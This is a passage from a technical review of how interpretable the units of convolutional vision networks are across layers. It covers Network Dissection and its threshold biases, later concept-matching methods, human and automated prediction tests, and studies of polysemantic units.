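Of all 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3 has the most object classes and conv5_1 the most parts. Conv5_1 leads only slightly in parts, but the number of object classes nearly doubles from conv5_1 to conv5_3, even though the two layers have the same width. The receptive field also grows from 132 to 196 pixels between them, which may partly explain the increase. The parts category is broad because it includes the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects. The list of concepts doesn't include textures, so the method cannot label texture units, which make up about a fifth of AlexNet's early and middle layers.

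The share of matching channels rises even more steeply with depth in ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) dissected a version trained on ImageNet and found 6, 13, 47 and 346 matching channels in its four stages, from conv2 to conv5. The stages have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so about 9%, 10%, 18% and 68% of them match. The paper calls these channels "unique detectors", but it counts every channel with an IoU of at least 0.04, even if another channel matches the same concept.

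The 346 channels therefore probably match far fewer than 346 concepts. Wang and colleagues also found that ResNet-34's channels grow more similar to one another with depth. To reduce this redundancy, they trained a second network with a penalty that pushes each layer's filters towards orthogonality, so that they respond to different things. This network had 6, 14, 57 and 365 matching channels. Most of the increase was in the last two stages, and the shape of the curve hardly changed.

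Layer width also complicates such comparisons. When Zhou and colleagues tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, the layer matched more concepts, but widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant increase beyond that. A very wide layer can therefore have a low ratio of unique detectors to units because the number of concepts it matches has stopped growing with width.

### Why early units score badly

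In AlexNet, people could interpret more than half of the conv1 units, while Network Dissection found a match for only 9% of the channels in ResNet-34's first stage. These figures come from different networks and rely on different standards. A second test by Bau and colleagues, whose conv1 result appears in the introduction, shows how much worse the automatic labels are in early layers. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's active regions highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether the phrase came from a person or the program.

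| Share of phrases that raters accepted | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| From Network Dissection | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

These percentages refer only to the interpretable units. In conv1, 37% of 57 units is about 21, or 22% of the layer. In conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138, or 54% of the layer. The share of units with a good description therefore more than doubles from conv1 to conv5 according to the automatic labels, but rises from 59% to 76% according to the human descriptions.

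Broden has few labels for colours and textures. Bau and colleagues blame this for the poor conv1 labels, and it explains part of the gap between conv1 and conv5. If conv1's colour, texture and object units had the acceptance rates that Zhou and colleagues report for those types in conv5, raters would accept the labels for about 58% of conv1 units. So the different mix of types accounts for about 13 of the 34 percentage points between the layers, and better labels within each type account for the other 21. This split is rough because conv5 has only 12 colour units. Even in conv5, raters accept only 39% of the automatic texture labels, compared with 96% of the human ones.

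The activation threshold is a separate source of bias. Let $\tau$ be the share of pixels on which a unit is active and $q$ the share that the concept covers. The two regions overlap most when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger, so the highest possible score is

$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(\tau, q)}{\max(\tau, q)}$$

With $\tau = 0.005$, the maximum IoU for a concept that covers a fraction $q > 0.005$ of pixels is $0.005/q$, which drops below 0.04 once $q$ exceeds 0.125. A unit therefore can't count as a detector for a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of pixels, even if it is active only on that concept. No unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of pixels either.

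Colours suffer most from this. The eleven names divide up all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9.1% of them and has a ceiling of 0.055. Any colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels is out of reach. The ceiling also determines how accurate a unit must be. Rearranging the IoU formula gives the smallest overlap that passes:

$$\text{overlap} \geq \frac{0.04\,(\tau + q)}{1.04}$$

For an average colour, the minimum overlap needed for a label is 0.37% of all pixels, or 74% of the unit's active region. For an object that covers 1% of pixels, it is 0.058%, or 12% of the active region. A unit can therefore be labelled a bus detector even if most of its active region falls on other things, which may help explain why Gale and colleagues found so few buses among the top images of units with that label.

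These figures assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels that enter the sums. Interpolation changes this share slightly, and restricting the sums to labelled images can change it a lot. All images have colour labels, so the sums for colours cover the whole of Broden. Only about a tenth of the images have texture labels. A unit active only on those images would be active on about 5% of their pixels, and its ceiling for a large region would be ten times as high. The 12.5% limit is therefore reliable for colours but less so for concepts whose labels cover fewer images.

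Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% for AlexNet's conv5. With looser thresholds, more units got general labels such as colours and textures. For example, once weaker responses counted, "brown" was the best match for both a unit that responds most strongly to paintings and one that responds most strongly to horses. They chose a tight threshold because it brings out fine distinctions, but this means that "horse unit" describes only the top 0.5% of that unit's responses.

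Some biases work against late units. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit that detects something more specific than any Broden concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, gets a low IoU for "chair" and may not be counted at all. This could matter for networks trained on ImageNet, where learning to distinguish many dog breeds favours late units that respond to only some dogs. The raters' votes show that the method is still biased towards late layers overall. The shift from colours to objects is a more reliable finding than the steep rise in totals, because it also appears in the human descriptions, which don't depend on the IoU or the threshold.

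### Rotating the units of conv5

Perhaps nearly every direction (weighted sum of units) in a late layer matches some concept, and single units are not special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an earlier study by Szegedy and others, had found no difference in interpretability between single late units and random weighted sums of them.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 conv5 units of the Places205 AlexNet. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and replaced the layer's output $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, so each new unit was a different mixture of all the old ones. If one unit responds to dogs and another to wheels, a 45-degree rotation produces one unit that responds to both and another that responds to the difference between them. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. With partial rotations $Q^\alpha$, the number fell gradually as $\alpha$ increased from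 0 to 1.

The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by $Q^T$ recovers the original activations and the rest of the network then gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn to use the rotated layer directly. They froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on Places365 and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without rotation and 51.7% with it.

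Bau and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times each for networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the number of unique detectors fell in both. The drop was larger for Places365, which had more detectors before rotation. The axes of conv5 thus match named concepts far better than random directions do, which suggests that the layer has a privileged basis. They rotated only conv5, so the experiment did not test whether early layers have one too.

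The rotation experiment also gives a reason to distrust collections of top images. When Zhou and colleagues inspected the patches that most activated one mixture in the rotated layer, it looked like a consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Szegedy and others had relied on such patches, which may be why they saw no difference between single units and mixtures.

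### Removing the units for ski resorts

A unit could match "snow" well without the classifier using it. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether VGG-16 uses the units in its conv5_3 layer by setting some of them to zero and measuring how well the network could still tell one scene class from all the others. They weighted the class and the rest equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They did not retrain the network, and they ranked the units by importance on training images before testing on new ones.

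| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, although the ranking didn't use the labels. Removing the 20 most important ski-resort units barely changed overall accuracy, so the lost accuracy on ski resorts isn't just a general effect of deleting units. Across classes, removing each class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6%.

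The units that mattered most to many scene classes had higher IoU with concepts than units that were important to one class or none. Snow and trees occur in many kinds of scene, so a unit that detects either one well helps with many classes and can't be very selective for any of them. In the last convolutional layer, a unit can therefore match a concept well and still have low class selectivity, so ranking units by class selectivity would probably miss some of the ones that are easiest to name.

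A unit can match a concept that is not among the training labels. Places365 has labels for scenes such as "runway" and "hangar" but none for aeroplanes, yet unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. A simple threshold on its response also separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so this result does not resolve Gale and colleagues' objection about rare classes.

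### Scenes, objects and training without labels

Comparisons between training tasks mostly concern the last convolutional layer. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors there than networks trained on ImageNet, and Bau and colleagues suggest that this is because a scene contains many objects. Units for ovens, tables and cupboards help a network recognise kitchens but are less useful for telling dog breeds apart. Using Broden may exaggerate the difference, since much of the dataset comes from ADE, a collection of scenes with labelled objects.

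Zhou and colleagues also examined networks that had learned without human labels, for instance by reordering the pieces of a scrambled image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Nearly all of these networks used AlexNet or a similar architecture. They had many texture detectors in conv5 but few object detectors. The network that predicted sounds had some object units, which makes sense because people and cars make sounds. A network that had learned to colour greyscale images had almost no colour units, because its input contained no colour.

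Whether units detect textures or objects depends on the task and training method as well as depth. A conv5 unit has the same receptive field and the same number of layers below it whichever task the network learned, but the proportions of texture and object detectors differ greatly between tasks. When the Places205 AlexNet was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors in conv5, though its accuracy was only slightly lower. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%.

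In the Places205 AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that these units had first detected textures or materials. Some units did switch from one object to another. One, for example, detected roads before it detected cars.

They also continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365. Of the 256 conv5 units, 139 kept their concept. One unit that detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows. Among the 117 units that changed, the old and new concepts shared a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18. Only 13 switched between similar objects. Some conv5 units labelled with an object may therefore depend heavily on the object's shape or surface, which would make the boundary between texture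 units and object units less sharp than the AlexNet table suggests.

### Combinations, formulas and open vocabularies

Network Dissection compares one unit with one concept at a time. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, asked how much better a concept matches a combination of units. For each concept $c$, they learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in the layer and predicted the concept's region from the weighted sum

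$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the unit's response grid, the bracket is 1 where the unit exceeds its 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. They used 682 Broden concepts with pixel labels and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They also learned similar weights for classification, that is, for deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in the image.

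| Share of concepts | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination at least as good as the best unit, segmentation | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Combination at least as good as the best unit, classification | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Units' own IoU correlates with their weights | 47% | 69% | 81% | 79% | 82% |

Combinations of units match most concepts better than single units do at every depth, so a well-matched unit in conv5 usually isn't the layer's whole representation of that concept. In the first row, single units seem to become sufficient for more concepts with depth, but Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these exceptions were concepts with 10 to 100 training images, for which the combination's weights overfitted, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image and were hard to locate on the coarse grids of late layers.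 The classification row has no clear trend.

The last row is more favourable to single units, because it suggests that a unit's IoU is a better guide to its weight in the combination in late layers than in early ones. But the row counts only statistically significant correlations, and conv1 has just 64 units in this version of AlexNet. With so few units, a correlation must be stronger to reach significance, which could explain some of the rise.

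The number of units needed also varies with the concept. In conv5, segmentation was best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The high number for colours may partly reflect the IoU ceiling, since a single unit can cover only a small area at the 0.5% threshold. *Net2Vec* also confirms that the training task matters. Combining units improved results five- to sixfold for self-supervised networks and two- to fourfold for supervised ones, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more units. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) still uses Network Dissection and the 16-unit version of *Net2Vec* as baselines for newer methods.

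Concepts can also be combined. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" that match a unit better than any single concept. They started from single concepts, then repeatedly extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some increase was inevitable, because a longer formula can always do at least as well as a shorter one.

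The individual examples are more persuasive than the average. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-term formula for sports fields other than football fields reached 0.17. Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seemingly unrelated concepts that share vertical rails, a pattern Broden has no label for. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

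They examined only one layer, so their results can't confirm or correct the trend with depth. The results do suggest that some late "object detectors" respond to a simpler visual pattern that several objects share. If formulas can recover such patterns in early and middle layers too, the automatic counts there should rise, though a list of objects is unlikely to be a good substitute for "edge at 30 degrees".

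*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names units without using pixel labels. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image, averages a unit's response over each image, and picks the word whose scores best match the unit's responses across all the images. The larger vocabulary helps most with late units, which the method gave labels such as "graduating" and "nursery". In the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where the correct labels are known, it named 58% of the tested units correctly even with Broden's vocabulary, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Its labels were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

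The open vocabulary has both advantages and drawbacks in early layers. Oikarinen and Weng report that their method can detect low-level concepts but sometimes gives them names that are too high-level, and that Network Dissection is good at low-level concepts as long as its dataset includes them. Their method also averages over the image, which discards the position of a response, so it can't distinguish a response to the grass from a response to the cow standing on it. Its accuracy can be measured objectively only at the output layer, which is the layer least like conv1.

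## How well people can predict a unit's response by layer

Network Dissection and its successors can name a unit only if a suitable name is on their list, which puts early units at a disadvantage. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people images that activate a unit and asking them to predict its response to new ones. In most networks trained on ImageNet, people predict the responses of early units about as well as those of late units. In CLIP networks, they predict later units better. Scores on an automated version of the test, run on a much larger set of networks, rise modestly over most of the networks' depth.

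### The two-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised the task for GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. The participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and, on the other side of the screen, nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, the query images, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant picks the one they think activates the unit more, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A unit's response to an image is the average of all the values in its response grid.

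In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials when the references were natural exemplars (photographs from the dataset). With synthetic images, made by a refined version of the search that Erhan and colleagues introduced, they chose correctly in 82%. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance, so they could not work out the answer from the query images alone. In a second experiment, 23 people saw a single strongly activating reference, and accuracy was only 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than those who didn't.

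Accuracy was reasonably high in most layers and in every branch of the Inception modules. Nobody told the participants which layer a unit came from, and they matched stripes and colours as well as parts of objects. They were only slightly more accurate on units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations than on randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant. This makes it less likely that published examples of units are unrepresentative, though with only ten participants, a moderate difference is still possible.

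### Nine networks and their layers

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the same task to more than 1,900 crowd workers. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed quality checks. To pass, workers had to solve practice trials, get at least four of five obvious trials right and take a plausible amount of time. Thirty people saw each unit, and the unit's score was the share of correct answers.

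With natural exemplars, the average score was about 80% for every network. To see whether scores depended on depth, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged them within each layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation between these averages and layer position. The correlation is 1 if the average rises from each layer to the next, 0 if it has no tendency to rise or fall, and −1 if it always falls.

| Network | Distinguishing feature | Rank correlation |
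|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | parallel branches | .28 |
| DenseNet-201 | layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers | .17 |
| ResNet-50 | shortcut connections | .16 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | trained on images altered to mislead it | .09 |
| WideResNet-50 | more units per layer | −.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | modern convolutional design | −.09 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | trained on images with captions | .39 |
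| ViT-B | vision transformer | .26 |
| CLIP ViT-B | vision transformer trained on images with captions | .64 |

Only the two CLIP correlations are statistically significant. The paper calls both strong, although .39 is moderate by most standards. For the six convolutional networks without caption training, the average correlation is about .08.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to predict and early layers harder. But the CLIP networks also learned from captions instead of class labels, so either the dataset size or the captions could be the cause. Lu and Wang's comparison of ResNet-50 with CLIP has the same problem.

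The low correlations for the other networks are weak evidence that depth makes no difference. The number of units, 84 per network, came from a calculation of how many were needed to detect a gap of ten percentage points between two networks. Spread over the layers of one network, they are few. ResNet-50 has about 50 convolutional layers and as many normalisation layers, and the study sampled from both, which comes to less than one unit per layer on average. Each unit's score is also uncertain. If people's true accuracy for a unit is 80%, the standard error after 30 answers is

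$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points, and units in the same layer differ considerably as well. This much noise pulls a correlation towards zero. A trend as steep as that of the concept matches in ResNet-34 would probably still have been visible, but a rise of a few points would not.

The study also left out the very first convolutional layers, because anyone can inspect their filters directly. The results therefore don't cover the edge and colour filters of a layer like conv1_1.

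### Less extreme images

A score of 80% applies to images that produce extreme responses. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues used the 180 training images that activate it most as candidate reference images and the next 20 as queries. Every strongly activating image that a participant saw was therefore among the unit's top 200 of about 1.3 million, or the top 0.015%.

For ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, they repeated the experiment with the same references but with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's responses. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and fell further at the lower ones. With synthetic references, which they tested only for ResNet-50, accuracy was then close to chance. The step to the 99th percentile goes from the top 200 images to about the 13,000th, though the paper describes it as small.

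These weaker responses may come from a different kind of image, in which case the references would not help people predict them. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this in the distribution of responses and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. That makes a sudden change in the kind of image less likely, but a unit could respond strongly to dogs and moderately to brown fur in general without producing two peaks.

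The units people predicted best in the easy version were not necessarily the ones they predicted best in the harder versions. A ranking of layers based on the top 200 images might therefore also change if the test covered more of each unit's range of responses.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Paying participants to test every unit of GoogLeNet, about seven thousand by the study's count, would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim compares the images' representations in several vision networks, which its developers fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity.

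Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two queries. The similarity $s(q, E)$ of a query to a set of references is the average of its similarities to the nine images. For each query, the method computes how much closer it is to the strong references than to the weak ones:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

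The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and the unit's machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks. The constant $\alpha$ is 0.16, chosen on 5% of the units with human scores so that the two kinds of score have a similar range. The paper prints $\alpha$ as a multiplier. But the similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the score could then never exceed 0.66, and the paper reports values up to 0.99. It presumably acts as a divisor, as written here.

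Suppose the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the other query's averages are 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta_+ = 0.30$ and $\Delta_- = -0.10$. Their difference, 0.40, divided by 0.16 is 2.5, which gives $p = 0.92$.

Across the units that people had already rated, the machine score correlated with the human score at .80. Because the human scores are noisy, even a perfect predictor would reach only about .82. For a more demanding check in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave them to 236 participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

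### Depth and width in 835 networks

The automated score made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network's depth, rises steadily, then drops again in the last tenth. It stays between about 0.78 and 0.90 throughout. Like the 2023 study, this one left out each network's first layer, but it also left out the last layer.

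The reported correlations with depth are .85 for convolutional and linear layers together and .77 for batch normalisation layers, much higher than those from the human study. However, Zimmermann and colleagues computed them from the averages of 30 groups of similar depth, which removes almost all the variation between units and can greatly raise a correlation. In an invented example where unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the average rises in a straight line by 0.03 from the first layer to the last, depth correlates with single units' scores at about .09. With 10,000 units in each of 30 groups, depth correlates with the group averages at about .99.

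The two studies are therefore compatible. A change of a few percentage points with depth is clear across millions of units but would be easy to miss in a sample of 84 units per network. Bau and colleagues' human descriptions of AlexNet showed a similar pattern, with a dip at conv2 and a gradual rise to conv5.

The curve may not describe convolutional classifiers trained only on ImageNet. The 835 networks include many vision transformers, whose linear layers the analysis groups with convolutions, and many networks pretrained on larger datasets. CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B had the highest correlations in the human study, so networks trained on larger datasets may account for some of the rise.

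Wider layers also had higher scores, with a correlation of .94 for the averages of five groups of convolutional and linear layers. In most convolutional networks, including VGG-16, later layers are also wider, so the data don't show whether units are easier to predict because their layer is late or because it is wide. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Training affects early and late layers differently. A ResNet-50 with random weights already scored above chance, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. After one pass through the training images, the average score rose to about 0.93, mainly because the late layers improved, while the early layers hardly changed. Over the remaining 99 passes, the average declined even as the network classified more accurately. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that many units first learn simple cues, such as blue for fish, and later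 replace them with more complex features that are harder to recognise. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that AlexNet's conv5 object units had started as texture or material units, but Network Dissection would easily miss an early preference for colour because its threshold is strict.

### A judge with its own bias

An automated judge can create a trend with depth if it imitates people better in some layers than in others. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found such a difference for LPIPS, an older similarity measure based on the feature maps of a classifier such as AlexNet. For each trial of the 2023 human study, they used LPIPS to pick the query image most similar to any of the nine strong references, then measured how well its picks predicted the participants' choices in ResNet-50.

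Agreement reached at most 0.71 in the stages layer1 and layer2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lower in later stages. LPIPS compares feature maps position by position, so it probably rates two photographs of dogs in different poses as quite dissimilar, but it rates two photographs with the same texture all over as similar. A curve based on LPIPS would therefore fall with depth even if people could predict the units of every layer equally well. For this reason, Klindt and colleagues limited the rest of their analysis of the network to layer1. They clustered images there and found that the resulting groups pointed to directions whose top images were more alike than those of single units.

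For single units, scores based on DreamSim correlate with people's at .80, compared with about .50 for scores based on LPIPS. For whole networks, both correlations are .95 or more, so a measure can agree well with people on averages and still be inaccurate for single units. DreamSim could also have the opposite bias and underrate early units, because it is designed to match judgements about whole pictures and may give more weight to what a picture shows than to details such as the orientation of its lines. The correlation of .80 pools units from all layers, so it can't rule this out.

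### Choosing by elimination

Human participants can also use a shortcut. If all the weakly activating references show corn and so does one of the queries, the other query must be correct, whatever the unit responds to. To test how much this matters, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

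ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Measured from these new baselines, ResNet-50 is behind, with 23 points to the transformer's 27. The ranking of layers could change in the same way. The weakest images for an early edge detector are presumably smooth and empty, which makes them easy to recognise as a group. A late unit measured after a ReLU may output zero for thousands of unrelated images, so its weak reference images would have little in common. Elimination would then inflate the scores of early units more than those of late ones and hide part of a rise with depth. This is a conjecture, because the experiment yields only one baseline per network.

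Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice task with two others. In one, people click where a feature should appear in a new image, and in the other, they describe the feature in words. The study compared six vision transformers using directions extracted from only the last representation of each, so the results do not show how predictability changes across layers.

### Why concept matches rise more steeply

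An early unit might respond to green and a late one to tractors. Network Dissection can hardly label the green unit, because of the IoU ceiling for colours, but it may well label the tractor unit. Class selectivity is also low for the green unit and high for the tractor unit. In the two-choice task, people should do well on both, since picking the greener of two photographs is as easy as picking the one with a tractor. The task requires only that the images which activate a unit share something visible that the others lack, regardless of how many classes share that property or whether a list of concepts includes it. Colin and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for equating interpretability with a match to such a list.

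The two methods also treat the position of a response differently. Network Dissection requires a unit's active positions to coincide with a labelled region, which is hard for a unit whose receptive field covers 14 pixels. The two-choice task averages the unit's response over the whole grid, so a small receptive field is much less of a handicap. For example, the top images for a small vertical-edge detector have vertical edges everywhere, such as fences or blinds, and people can match the overall pattern.

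Some of the contrast comes from how the studies summarise their results. Counting the units above a fixed threshold can exaggerate a gradual change. If IoU values cluster around 0.03 in one layer and 0.05 in the next, most units are below a threshold of 0.04 in the first layer and above it in the second, although the typical overlap has changed little. The two-choice score can understate a change, because with extreme images many units are already close to 100% and have little room to improve with depth. The rise in Bau and colleagues' human descriptions of AlexNet lies in between.

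Predictability may also stay level because two changes offset each other. Late units respond to more recognisable things, such as faces and wheels, but if more of them respond to several unrelated things, their reference images will be harder to interpret. An average score can't separate these effects. Separating them requires a measure of how varied a unit's top images are. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) checked automated measures of this kind against people's judgements.

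## Polysemantic units by layer

Manual inspection suggests that units in late layers mix unrelated features more often than units in early layers. Automated measures of polysemanticity produce conflicting results, partly because they measure different things.

### Reading InceptionV1 by hand

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) inspected individual units of InceptionV1. In early layers, they found clean curve detectors, which each respond to a curved line at one orientation. In later layers, they also found mixed units, including one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit from this line of work that responds to parts of cars and to cats' paws equally often and equally strongly, so neither response looks like a weak by-product of the other.

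This contrast between early and late layers may partly reflect what people notice. A unit that responds to both cats and cars is easy to recognise as polysemantic. An early unit that responds to thin lines at 30 degrees and to a coarse boundary between orange and blue may be just as mixed, but an observer could easily take its top images for one pattern because they don't show two objects with different names.

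Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched the early layers for features that don't correspond to single units. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $a$ from a long list of directions $d_k$:

$$a \approx b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and training keeps most of the weights $z_k$ at or near zero for any one input. The list can have more entries than the layer has units, so a feature spread over several units can have its own direction. Gorton found features that had been obscured in single units, including additional curve detectors.

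An early layer can have some units that respond only to curves while representing other curves through combinations of units. The units that respond only to curves don't show how common mixing is in that layer. A fair comparison between layers would require examining all the units in each layer, or a random sample of them, by the same standard.

### Two features, or one feature with two appearances

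O'Mahony and colleagues studied a layer with 2,048 units near the end of InceptionV3. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most, from a subset of ImageNet with 130 images per class. They described each image by each unit's average response to it, then grouped images with similar descriptions. For unit 35, one group showed apples and another showed sports scenes, while the images for unit 16 formed a single group showing elliptical shapes.

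They then averaged the descriptions within each group to get a direction in the layer, and looked for the images furthest along it. For unit 35, these images showed apples for one direction and sports for the other. In a small test with directions from eight units, eight people always picked out the image that didn't belong.

Most of the units O'Mahony and colleagues analysed showed some polysemanticity, but the number of image groups per unit depends on how different images must be to count as separate. Unit 1, which responds to underwater scenes, had two groups at one distance threshold (general scenes such as coral, and pictures of scuba divers) but only one at a higher threshold. They tune the threshold to the layer they study, so counts from different layers would not be comparable.

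Describing an image by the activity of the whole layer also brings in everything else in the picture. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a unit for vegetation on the horizon. Two of its images can seem far apart because one contains a boat and the other an aeroplane, although the unit responds to neither. To avoid this, they describe each image by the inputs that made the unit respond. For unit $k$ in layer $L$ and unit $i$ in the layer before it, they compute

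$$R_i = A_i^{L-1}\, \frac{\partial A_k^{L}}{\partial A_i^{L-1}}$$

where $A$ is a unit's activation. The derivative measures how strongly unit $k$ depends on unit $i$, so the product estimates how much unit $i$ contributed to this particular response. Two images with similar lists of contributions activated unit $k$ by the same route.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, sorting the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit into two clusters. In ResNet-50, one unit's images separated into lipsticks and boars. Another unit responded to white spots, with dark round objects in one cluster and birds' wings in the other. Other units seemed fairly monosemantic, such as one for lines and one for the structure of coral. Judged by CLIP, the method's clusters in ResNet-101 were more coherent than clusters based on the layer's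 own activations.

Separate routes are good evidence that a unit combines two inputs, but they don't prove that the inputs are unrelated. A unit that detects dogs' heads might receive input from one set of units that detects left-facing heads and another that detects right-facing heads. It would have two routes but still respond to one coherent feature. Late units are most likely to combine views this way, so a test based on routes alone could overstate polysemanticity near the output.

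In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) use class labels and contributions from the previous layer to identify polysemantic units in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. They first look for units that matter to at least two classes. A unit matters to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the layer's contribution to that class's score in at least three quarters of the class's training images. The layer has 2,048 units, so 3% is about 60 times the average share. For each of two such classes, they then average the previous layer's contributions to the unit. They call the unit polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5.

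Unit 1660 matters to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its similarity of 0.47 is just below the threshold for labelling a unit polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues chose that threshold by hand after checking that class pairs below it nearly always had unrelated meanings in WordNet, a database of word relations. The unit's top images and a synthetic image that activates it both show clocks and cauliflower, so the polysemantic label seems right here.

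They also split such units in two without changing the network's output. Let $w_1$ be the input weights that matter mainly for the first class, $w_2$ those for the second, and $w_s$ the rest. One new unit gets $w_1 + w_s$, another gets $w_2 + w_s$, and a third gets $w_s$ and enters with a negative sign:

$$(w_1 + w_s) + (w_2 + w_s) - w_s = w_1 + w_2 + w_s$$

The two new units' weights add up to the original weights. Averaged over all the identified units, the first new unit responded to images of the first class at 114% of the original strength and to images of the second at −9%. The second new unit responded at −21% and 125%, respectively. The original unit's responses to the two classes therefore depend on largely different inputs.

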